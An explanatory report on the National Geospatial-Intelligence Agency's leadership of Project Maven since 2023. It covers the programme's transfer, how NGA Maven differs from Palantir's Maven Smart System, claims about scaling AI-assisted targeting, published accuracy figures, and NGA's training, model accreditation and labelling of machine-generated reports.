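# The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's leadership of Project Maven since 2023

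## What NGA took over, and who has run it

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is both a US intelligence agency and a Pentagon combat support agency. It produces geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which is drawn from imagery and from data about places on Earth. Since January 2023 it has also run most of Project Maven, the programme the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply machine learning to military imagery and video. Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth directed the agency from June 2022 to November 2025, and Lt. Gen. Michele Bredenkamp succeeded him. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered NGA to give up part of its Maven role, the administration of the Maven Smart System. Commanders and their staffs use this software to see what Maven's models have found.

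The Pentagon started Project Maven because it had far more video than its people could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Precise military figures are not public, so the explainer cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's imagery. Computer vision, machine learning that finds and classifies objects in images, can do the first review. The model outputs detections, each indicating that a certain kind of object is probably at a certain place in the image.

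Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, interviewed Project Maven's founding director, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, at length for her 2026 book on the programme. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson says that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects, not only to sort footage. Cukor also pushed the military to use barely tested systems in live wars, arguing that they would never become reliable otherwise. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir became the main contractor. The programme NGA took over therefore already had real users, a combative culture and a habit of fielding systems before testing them thoroughly.

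### The transfer of 2022 and 2023

Vice Adm. Robert Sharp, Whitworth's predecessor, announced the move in April 2022 at the GEOINT Symposium, the field's annual conference. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that President Biden's budget request for fiscal 2023 gave NGA operational control of Maven's GEOINT services, which had belonged to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security. Sharp said the transfer included labelled data, AI algorithms, the means of testing and evaluating them, and the platform.

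Labelled data are images in which people have marked the objects of interest, and the models learn from them. Testing shows how often a trained model is right, and on what kinds of image. The platform runs the models and sends their detections to users. If one agency holds all of these, it controls a model from its first training example to the output that reaches a military unit, and it is solely responsible if the model is poor.

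Sharp's case for moving Maven to NGA was mostly about expertise. The agency already had its own machine-learning effort and had cooperated with Maven since 2017, so the transfer combined two overlapping projects in one agency. It also employed imagery analysts, who could train the models and judge and interpret their results. Whitworth later gave a reason more closely tied to combat. "All targeting is inherently geospatial," he said in DefenseScoop's *NGA working with combatant commands to integrate ‘Maven’ AI capabilities into workflows*, explaining that targeting means an intended effect at a particular place and time. On that view, NGA would have had a part in targeting even without AI, because its work is locating things on the Earth.

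The handover was slow. Mark Munsell, then NGA's chief technology officer, told a symposium that it would happen over the next fiscal year, according to Defense One's *NGA Will Take Over Pentagon’s Flagship AI Program* (2022). He said the agency was still finding staff and leaders and setting up a program office, but promised that the forces using Maven would see no gap in service. Ronald Moultrie, the under secretary whose office was giving up the program, said at the same symposium that the Defense Department was still working to satisfy Congress.

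Congress then unintentionally delayed the transfer. Fiscal 2023 began on 1 October 2022 under a continuing resolution instead of a full budget. This stopgap keeps spending level and doesn't fund new initiatives, including Maven's move. Margaret Palmieri was deputy head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which was waiting for its own share of Maven. She called the stopgap "the one thing that has prevented the whole transition", Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*.

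NGA took operational control in January 2023, according to Albon's report that May for the defence outlet C4ISRNET on the agency's progress. Some accounts, including one from the government technology news site MeriTalk, put the takeover in 2022. MeriTalk is probably counting from the announcement or from the division of responsibilities, which did happen that year. January 2023 is the better date for when NGA became answerable for the work.

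The non-GEOINT parts of Maven went to the CDAO. According to CSIS, the CDAO paid for licences to the Maven Smart System and managed its text-based functions, while NGA handled the geospatial work, including the production of computer-vision models. The intelligence undersecretariat stopped running the programme but, DefenseScoop reported, had oversight of it. Dividing Maven among three offices made it harder to establish who was responsible for what.

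The last formal step came on 7 November 2023, when NGA Maven, as the agency now called its part, became a program of record, meaning a Pentagon programme with approved requirements and its own budget line. Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023) quotes the agency as saying that this took nine months of work on requirements, documents and approvals. NGA chose the Software Acquisition Pathway, a Pentagon procedure for buying and updating software in short cycles. Rachael Martin, who directed NGA's Maven Office, had explained the reasoning two weeks earlier. MeriTalk reported her as saying that Maven had been a fine pathfinder but needed stability and long-term planning, so that forces in the field could trust it to last. She also promised to keep the speed Maven had been known for, although Cukor's way of working conflicts with that of a program of record.

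### NGA Maven and the Maven Smart System

The name Maven refers to two different things, and much of the confusion about NGA's role comes from conflating them. NGA Maven consists of the labelled data, the computer-vision models, their testing and the platform that delivers the models' detections. The Maven Smart System (MSS) is Palantir's software, which puts those detections and a great deal of other military data on one map and guides users through the steps of targeting.

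In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs an airfield where a mobile missile launcher is parked beside the runway. Analysts have marked launchers in many earlier images, and NGA has trained a model on those examples and tested it. NGA Maven's work ends when the model processes the new image and returns a detection, which identifies a probable launcher and gives its coordinates.

The detection now passes into MSS as one data feed among many. CSIS, citing Manson, reports that Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. A user at a headquarters sees a yellow box around the launcher and can check whether the label is right. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how a few mouse clicks move a detection into a targeting workflow, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven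 Smart System transition* (2026). The software then helps the user work out which aircraft or weapon is best placed to strike. CSIS adds that the user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike in the same system, and watch the result through surveillance feeds.

The military has its own terms for the judgements made between the yellow box and the strike. Positive identification (PID) is a judgement, with a stated confidence, that an object or person is what the attacker takes it to be. Distinction is the rule in the law of war that attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. The target engagement authority is the commander or official with the power to approve a strike. A detection is a probable label on part of an image, so it settles none of these matters. The object labelled a launcher in the example could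 be a decoy or a fuel truck.

Neither system strictly depends on the other. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA's summary of its work, includes sharing models and detections with partners "for use in their existing tools", so a detection can reach a commander who has never opened MSS. Whitworth said in 2023 that NGA had made sure Maven's models could run on other machine-learning platforms. MSS also takes in a lot of data that NGA does not produce, such as troop records and supply data. The distinction matters most when something goes wrong. If a model labels a bus as a launcher, the first questions are for NGA, about the model's training data and tests, but if the detection is correct and the map beside it shows civilians where they were last month, the fault lies elsewhere in the system.

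NGA had a larger administrative role in MSS than CSIS's account suggests, in which the CDAO paid for the software and NGA supplied the vision models. Feinberg's 2026 order took system administration, oversight and support of MSS away from NGA, which means that NGA had been doing all three. NGA was also the authorizing official for MSS, the body that accepts a system's security risk and permits it to run on military networks.

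Whitworth added to the confusion between MSS and NGA's own models. In Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*, which describes NGA simply as the agency that manages the programme, he said the fast-growing use of MSS showed the platform's "popularity" and was keeping NGA "busy". In May 2025 he presented a $28 million contract with Palantir, to give more NGA analysts access to MSS, as one of the agency's own investments in AI. MeriTalk (2025) reported this as an expansion of Project Maven and said that MSS analyses the imagery. ECS, a contractor that integrates AI for the programme, went further. Its *Maintaining Decision Advantage on the Battlefield* includes a quotation about "our marquee targeting program of record, NGA Maven", whose user base had more than quadrupled. That looks like the same growth that Whitworth credited to MSS. This may not have been deliberate, since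 NGA did administer the software. But it let the agency count the popularity of Palantir's interface as evidence for its own models, even though users may like the interface when the models' labels are inaccurate.

### The officials

Whitworth was director of intelligence for the Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior military officers, when the president nominated him to lead NGA (Strout, 2022, *President nominates new chief for National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency*). Sharp had announced Maven's transfer two months before Whitworth arrived, so Whitworth did not choose the programme. He carried the transfer through, won the programme its formal status and spoke for it in public.

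He praised Maven warmly but gave few details. In May 2023 he said that under NGA it had located targets more accurately, improved its testing and contributed to some of the nation's most important operations. When DefenseScoop asked for a concrete example, he said he was "dying to tell that story" but could not, and pointed instead to the enthusiasm of three-star commanders he had served with. Secrecy is a fair reason not to discuss operations, but it leaves the early claims of progress resting on his word, because he gave no error rates and no comparison with what the models could do before the transfer.

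Munsell provided technical continuity. He was chief technology officer when Sharp announced the move, and by May 2023 he headed Data and Digital Innovation, the directorate that contains the Maven Office. He said NGA's main task in Maven was to improve the algorithms so that they detected targets better. He told Albon that NGA had not usually trained its models to recognise destroyed equipment, but the war in Ukraine showed that it should, since a commander needs to know whether a tank is still a threat. The agency then began training models on images of wrecks. Because NGA controls the labelled data, its staff decide which categories the models are trained to detect, and the models cannot identify any others.

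Munsell later also became NGA's chief AI officer, while still leading the directorate that housed Maven. NGA announced that he would compile an inventory of the agency's AI projects, recommend new ones, and establish AI governance, including a training course called GREAT and a review of models called AGAIM. Combining the two roles can work well because the person writing the rules knows the models, but it also meant that the check on the programme was not independent of it.

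Martin ran Maven from day to day. *Rachel Martin*, a speaker's biography from the United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation, describes a career spent largely in naval intelligence. She began as an analyst of the Latin American drug trade and later directed a programme at the Office of Naval Intelligence for tracking activity at sea. Before joining NGA, she managed a project at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to automate the Defense Department's business processes. She had both used intelligence and tried to get a large bureaucracy to adopt software, which was good preparation for turning Maven into a permanent programme. Her office's chief technology officer, Sean Batir, left government in 2025.

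### The handovers of 2025 and 2026

Bredenkamp became NGA's ninth director on 5 November 2025. NGA's *Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp* lists command of a targeting squadron in Joint Special Operations Command, several deployments to Afghanistan and command of the Army's Intelligence and Security Command. She had also been vice director of the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, which her predecessor, Whitworth, had led.

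She had been in post for four months when Feinberg signed his memo of 9 March 2026, during the war with Iran. He directed the Pentagon to make MSS a program of record in its own right by the end of the fiscal year, 30 September. NGA Maven had held that status since 2023, and MSS still needing it confirms that the two were separate programmes all along. Feinberg wanted stable funding and "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management". He also wanted MSS at the centre of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, weapons and commanders of every service. That purpose is far wider than GEOINT, which partly explains why an imagery agency no longer seemed the right place for the software.

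The memo contained almost two dozen instructions. Those that touched NGA, as DefenseScoop set them out, were these:

- Administration, oversight and support of MSS were to pass from NGA to a program office in the CDAO. CSIS gives 30 days as the limit for moving oversight.
- The Pentagon's research and engineering undersecretariat was to replace NGA as authorizing official for MSS and for the commercial cloud infrastructure that goes with it.
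- All MSS contracts were to move to an existing Army agreement.

Feinberg's memo let the research and engineering undersecretariat change the timetable if a task threatened to disrupt the delivery of MSS to its users. It also asked for a study of whether MSS should end up in a new CJADC2 office, so MSS may not stay at the CDAO. The move was something of a return for Stanley, who had joined the intelligence undersecretariat in late 2021 as the lead for Project Maven and was still working there when NGA took the programme over.

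Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the timeline aggressive for a system that had grown so fast. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), she also argued that Maven succeeded because it had very little structure and that formal status might now stifle it, a worry that applies equally to NGA's 2023 effort. But she allowed that a program of record prompts the services to organise training and maintenance, which they had neglected.

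It is unclear whether the transfer met its deadline. Eight days before the deadline, Stanley was speaking for MSS at a conference, and Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, wrote that Feinberg had directed the new status but not that it had taken effect. On 1 October, the first day of the new fiscal year, the Marine Corps widened access to MSS across its commands. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported that an updated implementation plan was still to come and that the Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about the expansion. Only Prior (2026), in *Palantir Technologies*, a short article for investors, states outright that MSS has become a program of record, and he cites no official notice. The CDAO was most likely acting as the owner of MSS by September 2026, though some of the paperwork may have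 been unfinished.

It is a little clearer what NGA kept, at least on paper. The instructions concern MSS, not model development. Manson told DefenseScoop that, going by the wording, nothing would in theory change for NGA's Maven, but that this needed checking. NGA referred questions about the turnover to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security. On that reading, NGA should still have the labelled data, the models and their testing. Its control of the platform is less certain. Palantir said in 2024 that NGA's Maven provided the cloud infrastructure for the CDAO's command-and-control work, and Feinberg has now given authority over MSS's cloud to another office. If NGA's models run on that same infrastructure, the agency still builds them but needs outside permission to deploy them.

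## What the officials meant by scaling AI-assisted targeting

Whitworth and his colleagues used "scale" loosely to mean any of four things: NGA searching more imagery, its models producing more detections, more people using the results, or a targeting cell getting from sensing to strike in less time. A programme can do well on one of these and badly on another. For instance, if analysts have no time to check the extra detections, searching more imagery only moves the backlog from viewing images to checking labels.

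The officials have given at least one figure each for imagery, detections, users and time. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted through 40 percent more sensor imagery in a year with help from computer vision. In a May 2025 speech, Whitworth put detections at "millions" a day. The figures for users and time come from the same speech and need more explanation.

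### From a label to a detection

Whitworth explained how the models learn at a November 2024 event transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*. Analysts label images for the models separately from the "structured observations" in which they already record what they see. During training, the model predicts what is in each labelled image, and software compares the prediction with the analyst's label and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Engineers then run the trained model on new images, a step known as inference. The model gives each candidate object a score, and those above a chosen threshold become detections.

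The number of detections depends on that threshold. If engineers lower it, the model catches more real launchers but also marks more fuel trucks as launchers, so the count rises even though the model has not changed. A figure of millions of detections a day therefore indicates how much checking the models create, but does not show how many real objects they find.

Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. The analysts best able to label images have little time for it. Whitworth said that the average analyst starts the day with a stack of requirements, many of them about warning of threats, and that it would be unfair to ask them to spend another 15 percent of the day labelling. NGA decided to pay for labels instead, through a $700 million request for proposals called Sequoia.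 Whitworth hoped labelling would one day be part of an analyst's ordinary work, and NGA lists converting structured observations into labels among its aims. When someone suggested encouraging staff who were uncomfortable with AI to retire early, he refused at once, because analysts with decades of experience are the ones who can train the models.

Whitworth explained why the search needs machines by comparing it with the camera at an airport gate. A traveller's face fills about 80 percent of that camera's view, and the traveller wants to be recognised. The objects NGA looks for fill "two one hundred thousandths of a percent" of the view, he said, and their owners are often hiding them. In an image of one billion pixels, the face would fill 800 million pixels and the object 200, a patch about 14 pixels on each side. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, which is about as sharp as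 commercial satellite imagery gets, the image covers 90 square kilometres, the area of a small city, and the object is about four metres long, the length of a car.

Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that he had "fuzzed up" the maths so that nobody could work out the resolution of the imagery. A few months later he told The Cipher Brief that the object fills about 2/100th of a percent of the view, which would be 200,000 pixels in the same image, a thousand times his earlier figure. Both figures show that the object is hard to find, but they don't measure how well the models find it.

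### The May 2025 figures

In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024 and more than twice as many as in January 2025. They reached it through more than 35 tools belonging to the military services and the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as space. Whitworth didn't define "active", and CSIS gives the same 20,000 as the user count for MSS, so it is hard to know how many of these people relied on NGA's detections. Harper put MSS use at more than 100,000 personnel in September 2026.

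Whitworth also said that the models' latency, meaning the time they take to run inference, had improved by 80 percent in the year after NGA Maven became a program of record. Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* defines latency more broadly, as the time between an object's appearance and its detection. That can be much longer, because a satellite has to take the picture and send it down before inference can start. If delivery took 50 minutes and inference ten, an 80 percent cut in inference time would reduce the total from 60 minutes to 52. Whitworth credited the improvement to better models and to buying enough computing power early, and he warned that rising demand could make it temporary.

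A third figure, the time between sensing a target and engaging it, fell from hours to minutes for one unit's targeting cell in a recent exercise. It covers more of the process, including the human steps as well as the model's, so it better measures what a commander cares about. But it comes from one unnamed cell in one exercise, where a wrong identification kills nobody, and it has no start and end times.

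Whitworth said that 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps had recently matched and even exceeded the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Probasco (2024) had published the same comparison nine months earlier in *Building the Tech Coalition*, drawing on interviews that ended in February 2024 and on a development exercise her team watched. She wrote that the corps could match the older cell, not that it had exceeded it, and she credited MSS. She did not specify how performance was measured, and she gave no accuracy figure. The corps was also running Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that builds up from simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The labour saving is still impressive, since staff without MSS had to collect data and pass requests along by hand. The result encouraged Army leaders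 to aim for a thousand targeting decisions an hour.

None of these figures measures accuracy. Whitworth said in the same speech that nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then said the best way to measure a year's progress was how quickly the models ran inference, but a model can run quickly and still mistake vans for launchers.

### What is known about accuracy

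NGA lists improving its models' accuracy to "meet or exceed" human performance among Maven's successes, but it gives no numbers. The published numbers come from other sources, and most describe older models. A Lawfare review of Manson's book reports that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine also caused problems. In one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps.

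A "success rate" may not distinguish between missing a real object and reporting one that isn't there. According to the review, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, the 90-square-kilometre image above would have 900 false detections, even if it showed only one real launcher. The image contains five million patches of 200 pixels, so the model would be wrong about one patch in 5,500 and right about 99.98 percent of them. Searching more imagery for rare objects multiplies the false detections unless the models also improve.

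The models may well have improved. NGA has had them since January 2023, and computer vision has advanced a great deal since the war in Ukraine began. But outsiders can't check, because the agency has not published an error rate for any category of object. Probasco found that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. But that corps had helped build the system, with engineers working beside its soldiers, and someone who has just received one of 100,000 accounts is much less likely to notice such a drop.

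### The contracts

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir for MSS, worth up to $480 million and initially meant for five combatant commands. A year later it raised the ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion. The ceiling only limits what the Pentagon may order, although Maher (2025), in *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*, treated the change as an increase in spending. An Army official quoted in DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) said the Army was preparing for future demand and that "No acquisition decisions have been made." By mid-2026 the government had committed about $329 million, roughly a quarter of the ceiling, according to the contract-tracking site HigherGov.

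For NGA, scaling up AI has meant paying a lot of people to label the data it learns from. "It sure does take a lot of people to get there," Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations. The Sequoia request for labels was 25 times as large as NGA's $28 million contract for its analysts to use MSS.

### The argument for scale

NGA's leaders have made much the same case since 2023. They say imagery is growing faster than people can review it, so machines have to search it. They argue that faster searches let commanders act sooner, and that NGA's adversaries will gain if the agency slows down.

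The growth in imagery is the best-supported part. Bredenkamp (2026) told a House Armed Services subcommittee in April that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal 2032. Some of that growth is the government's choice, since it pays for many of the new satellites. Chris Parrett, who leads NGA's new Rapid Capabilities Office, said at a July 2026 event that most organisations already have plenty of data and models, and that the harder work is preparing the data and coordinating the models (United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation, *Mission Focus*). His objection weakens the case for collecting more data but not the case for machine search, because people can't review what the agencies already hold.

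Munsell told MeriTalk in late 2023 that AI was "mandatory" for this reason and that NGA could not keep up with the incoming data without it. But Gina Hurtado, who manages ASPEN, NGA's programme for modernising imagery analysis, said at the July event that modern models detect objects very well but produce far more detections than analysts can validate. If an analyst needed ten seconds for each, a million detections would occupy about 350 analysts for an eight-hour day, and Whitworth spoke of millions. Hurtado proposed that a second model check the first, with people reviewing only the higher-confidence results. This would leave analysts fewer detections to check, but two models trained on the same labels are likely to share the same weaknesses, and nobody would review a real launcher that both had scored as doubtful.

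The claim about adversaries is harder to assess. Some technology leaders were calling for a pause in AI development at the time, and Munsell said he understood their fear that it could get out of hand. "We certainly won't pause our development of AI at NGA," he told MeriTalk, because the agency's goals were to make the country safer and it was at some risk of being slower than its adversaries. Having good goals does little to address the fear of losing control. Faster detection also makes a strike safer only if the commander uses the saved minutes to check the detection, and a race with adversaries discourages checking. Munsell offered no evidence of how fast the adversaries were. When someone asked Whitworth about China a year later, he was impressed by the growth of its surveillance but doubted that its officials pass bad news to their superiors as quickly as Americans do. If he is right,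 part of the American advantage lies in how people report to one another, and large numbers of unchecked detections could damage that advantage.

The officials add that machines free analysts for work that needs judgement. But Nextgov's *Want to join NGA?* (2026) mentions an NGA deputy director of human development who feared that employees would depend on AI until their skills atrophied. Panellists at the July event replied that critical thinking becomes more valuable when nobody can take a machine's output on faith. That is true, but a skill can become more valuable while people get less practice at it. If analysts' skills did atrophy, that would also be a problem for NGA's models, which learn from labels that skilled people make.

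### Bredenkamp's "AI first" plan

Bredenkamp wants to extend AI from searching imagery to most of what the agency does. On 6 May 2026 she announced a framework she called NGA's "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). It would cover every stage of intelligence work, along with purchasing, partnerships, business operations and the governance of AI. She also told Parrett's office to accept more risk in what it buys in order to reduce risk in operations. Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* adds that she wants to keep cutting the time between collecting intelligence and making a decision.

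Parrett said in July that this would mean an analyst submits one request and AI retrieves the data, prepares it, helps with the analysis and writes the report in several formats. Panellists at the same event thought one analyst might responsibly oversee dozens, hundreds or even more than a thousand processes at once, according to USGIF. An analyst looking at a thousand in an eight-hour shift would have less than 30 seconds for each. Rear Adm. Michael Baker, NGA's associate operations director, told a conference in June that every employee must take AI training and every new recruit must prove some ability with AI, Nextgov reported, as the agency rebuilds its workforce after the cuts of 2025.

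Bredenkamp said in May that the framework would be available "very soon". NGA does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. In her public remarks about the framework, Bredenkamp set no accuracy target and no limit on how many processes one analyst may supervise.

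## Training people, accrediting models and labelling machine-made reports

NGA's leaders set up three safeguards against bad detections. GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT), a course for people who build or use the models, might stop an engineer from skipping a test. Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), a graded review of the models, can expose weak ones. NGA also labels machine-made reports to warn readers that an analyst may not have looked at the image.

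### The training course

In October 2023 Martin described the course as open to anyone in NGA or the wider GEOINT community with a role in developing AI. MeriTalk reported that it would focus on the risks at every stage of development. Two months later Whitworth (2023) called it a certification programme in *Remarks as delivered by NGA Director Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth*. Anna Rubinstein, NGA's first chief of responsible AI, led the work on it. She reported to Munsell and had earlier directed Maven's testing as a contractor.

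DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly* gives the fullest account of the course. The version for developers began in April 2024 and the version for users in May. The lessons follow an AI system from its requirements through data and models to deployment. At the end, students join an imaginary red team, a group that looks for a system's faults, and work through a problem with a model in three rounds, each with a plot twist. NGA says the course also covers the law of armed conflict and how to limit collateral damage, the military's term for unintended harm to civilians and their property.

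Students finish by signing a pledge "to develop or use AI responsibly" (NGA, 2024). Whitworth described the pledge more specifically, telling the Council on Foreign Relations audience that students promise to adhere to four principles of the law of war: distinction, humanity, necessity and proportionality. Humanity forbids needless suffering, necessity limits force to what a legitimate military aim requires, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain.

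Whitworth also said that everyone who touches the code takes GREAT. Five months earlier, the course had been compulsory only in Munsell's directorate and optional for the rest of NGA. That directorate contains the Maven Office, so the rule probably covered most of the NGA staff who build Maven's models. It did not cover an officer at a combatant command who sees a yellow box on a map and has to decide how far to trust it. Whitworth said NGA was setting up a way to give the training to many people in military commands, but he did not say it would be compulsory for them.

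Munsell compared GREAT with an older NGA responsibility, qualifying people to derive coordinates from imagery precisely enough to guide a weapon. The comparison is a little generous to GREAT, because an examiner can measure how far a student's coordinate is from the correct location but has no such measure for responsible use of AI. Rubinstein acknowledged the difficulty to DefenseScoop, saying it is easy to say AI should be transparent and unbiased, but "How do you know when you've actually gotten there?"

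### The levels of accreditation

Whitworth announced AGAIM on 30 August 2024 at a breakfast with reporters (Defense Writers Group, 2024). He said it evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". He wanted good models because positive identification depends on them and a mistake could force the country to apologise, as DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) also reported.

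In November he described four levels:

1. Reviewers look at the team's documentation, the certification of its people and its training regimen.
2. They look harder at the training data.
3. They compare the model's outputs with its inputs.
4. Whitworth did not say what this level would examine, only that NGA would probably not get there for a while.

Whitworth said he had based AGAIM on the military's scale for estimating collateral damage, but the two scales run in opposite directions. Planners begin a collateral damage estimate with a basic check and move to the next level only if the strike fails it, so a high level is a warning. A model moves up AGAIM by passing, so a high level means it has passed more scrutiny. An officer used to the older scale could easily mistake a high AGAIM level for a warning.

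Readers can't tell whether anyone has checked an "accredited" model's answers unless they know its level. For example, a launcher detector trained only on images of desert could pass level one if its team had kept good records and certified its staff. A reviewer at level two should notice that the data include no snow or jungle. At level three, the reviewer could see how many launchers the model gets wrong, provided that the test images include such terrain. Maven's own models had this problem with unfamiliar terrain when they were moved from Afghanistan to the Philippines.

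By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, Whitworth told that year's GEOINT Symposium. One was in use in NGA Maven and the other came from a partner in the intelligence community. He did not give the accreditation level of either. He also said NGA had set criteria for its own model card, a short document that normally records what a model is for, what data it was trained on and how well it did in tests. A good card could show a commander's staff, for example, that a launcher detector had never been tested in snow, but Whitworth did not list what NGA's card must contain.

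Two accredited models is a small number. At the 2024 breakfast, Whitworth had declined to say how many models NGA had but called the growth significant, so the accredited Maven model was one of an unknown and rising total. Two also appears to be the latest count of accredited models that NGA has made public. Markham, NGA's deputy director, described Maven's growth to Congress in *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham* (2026) but did not mention accreditation.

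Even a level-three pass applies only to the model as it was on the day of the review. Whitworth warned the reporters that clever adversaries would "confound" the training data and the models, and said he trusted analysts with decades of experience to notice and have the models recalibrated. That is sensible, but it depends on those analysts still looking at the images.

### False alarms and missed objects

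A level-three reviewer would need to measure what share of the models' detections are false alarms. If, hypothetically, the models produced one million detections a day and 1 percent were false alarms, analysts would face 10,000 false alarms daily.

These figures don't show how many real objects the model missed, and the false-alarm rate would be the same whether it missed few or many. If the day's images contained one million real objects, the model missed 10,000 of them, or 1 percent. If they contained 1.98 million, it missed 990,000, or half.

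Analysts can't find the objects a model missed by checking its detections, because those objects produced none. Someone has to mark every object in a sample of images by hand and compare the result with the model's output. AGAIM's third level could include this test, but Whitworth's description is too brief to show whether it does. If reviewers looked only at false alarms, a developer could improve the score by raising the detection threshold, which would make the model miss more real objects.

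False alarms and misses can both get people killed. A false alarm can lead users to target a fuel truck. A miss can leave a launcher free to fire. The model may also find a launcher but miss a bus beside it, and a hurried user may take the blank space on the map to mean that nobody is there.

### Whether accreditation is compulsory

NGA does not appear to have published any rule requiring models to be accredited before the military uses them in targeting. When a reporter asked at the 2024 launch whether industry would have to take part, Whitworth would not say whether NGA would mandate it. But he said that for a model on a Pentagon or GEOINT system that makes calls at GEOINT's levels of certainty, "we're going to expect to see that it's with an accredited model." By May 2025 he used weaker language, encouraging others to seek accreditation.

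That September, he gave part of the reason in AFCEA's *Terabytes From Space*, saying that NGA's statutory role in AI standards is "only a coordination responsibility". That limits what NGA can demand of a combatant command or a military service, but it doesn't obviously prevent NGA from imposing a rule on the models in NGA Maven, which it runs. NGA may have an internal rule for them.

Whitworth also didn't want AGAIM to become like an authority to operate, the security approval that software needs before it can run on government networks. He said people waiting for one just sit and wait. According to ExecutiveGov's *NGA Developing AI Standards to Manage Growing Space Data*, he wanted NGA to train the commands and services to accredit models themselves, and he created a post for a head of AI standards. He also wanted "no hobby shops", meaning units that build models without reliable data or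 tested methods. These two aims conflict to some extent, because a command that accredits its own model avoids the wait but is judging work it already wants to use.

In May 2026, SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reported an NGA campaign in which companies could put their computer-vision models through a 90-day accreditation process. Companies whose models are accredited could have an advantage in competing for government contracts. Accreditation was probably still voluntary at that point, because it would give no bidder an advantage if the contracts already required it.

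Making AGAIM compulsory would still leave the hardest part of targeting to people. AGAIM reviews one model at a time, whereas Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he always looks for several overlapping sources behind a positive identification. AGAIM also doesn't cover how much a user lets the model decide. Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024) quotes Whitworth as saying that nobody should fear a "singularity where code takes over and makes decisions". He then said that NGA was "not addressing autonomy necessarily", just the quality of the model. This weakens his reassurance, because people may well hand more decisions to a model once they know it is good.

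### Reports that no human has touched

In 2025 Whitworth disclosed that NGA was sending out intelligence that no person had handled. He said in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* that every such product carries a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT", and suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to use such a label routinely. He wanted combatant commanders, the secretary of defense and the president to know what they were looking at so that they could judge the risk and ask questions.

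The label includes a matrix, which software fills in for each product. It shows whether a machine did the exploitation (working out what an image contains) or the dissemination (sending the result to readers). Readers have little extra to worry about when software only distributes an analyst's findings, but when software interprets the image, an error may reach them without anyone having had a chance to catch it. Whitworth called the products "100 percent machine-generated", though the matrix suggests that machines don't always do both jobs.

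NGA would not release the template, so it may contain more than Whitworth mentioned. He did not say that it names the model, gives an error rate or shows whether the model has passed AGAIM. A reader who learns only that a machine interpreted the image can't tell how much caution is needed. Adding the model's level under AGAIM, NGA's existing accreditation scheme, would help.

NGA deserves some credit for such a candid label, because without it a reader would naturally assume that an analyst had checked the report. There is a reasonable case for sending some reports unchecked, since a routine report that waits hours for an analyst may arrive too late to be useful, and the reader can always ask for a second look. But the label could shift the job of checking from an imagery analyst to a reader who has less skill at it and probably no time. Whitworth said in the same talk that in targeting,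 warning and safety of navigation, a model may need to be "humble enough" to accept a human's double check. Those are the three missions he usually gives for the whole agency, so it is hard to see which reports he thought could safely go without that check.

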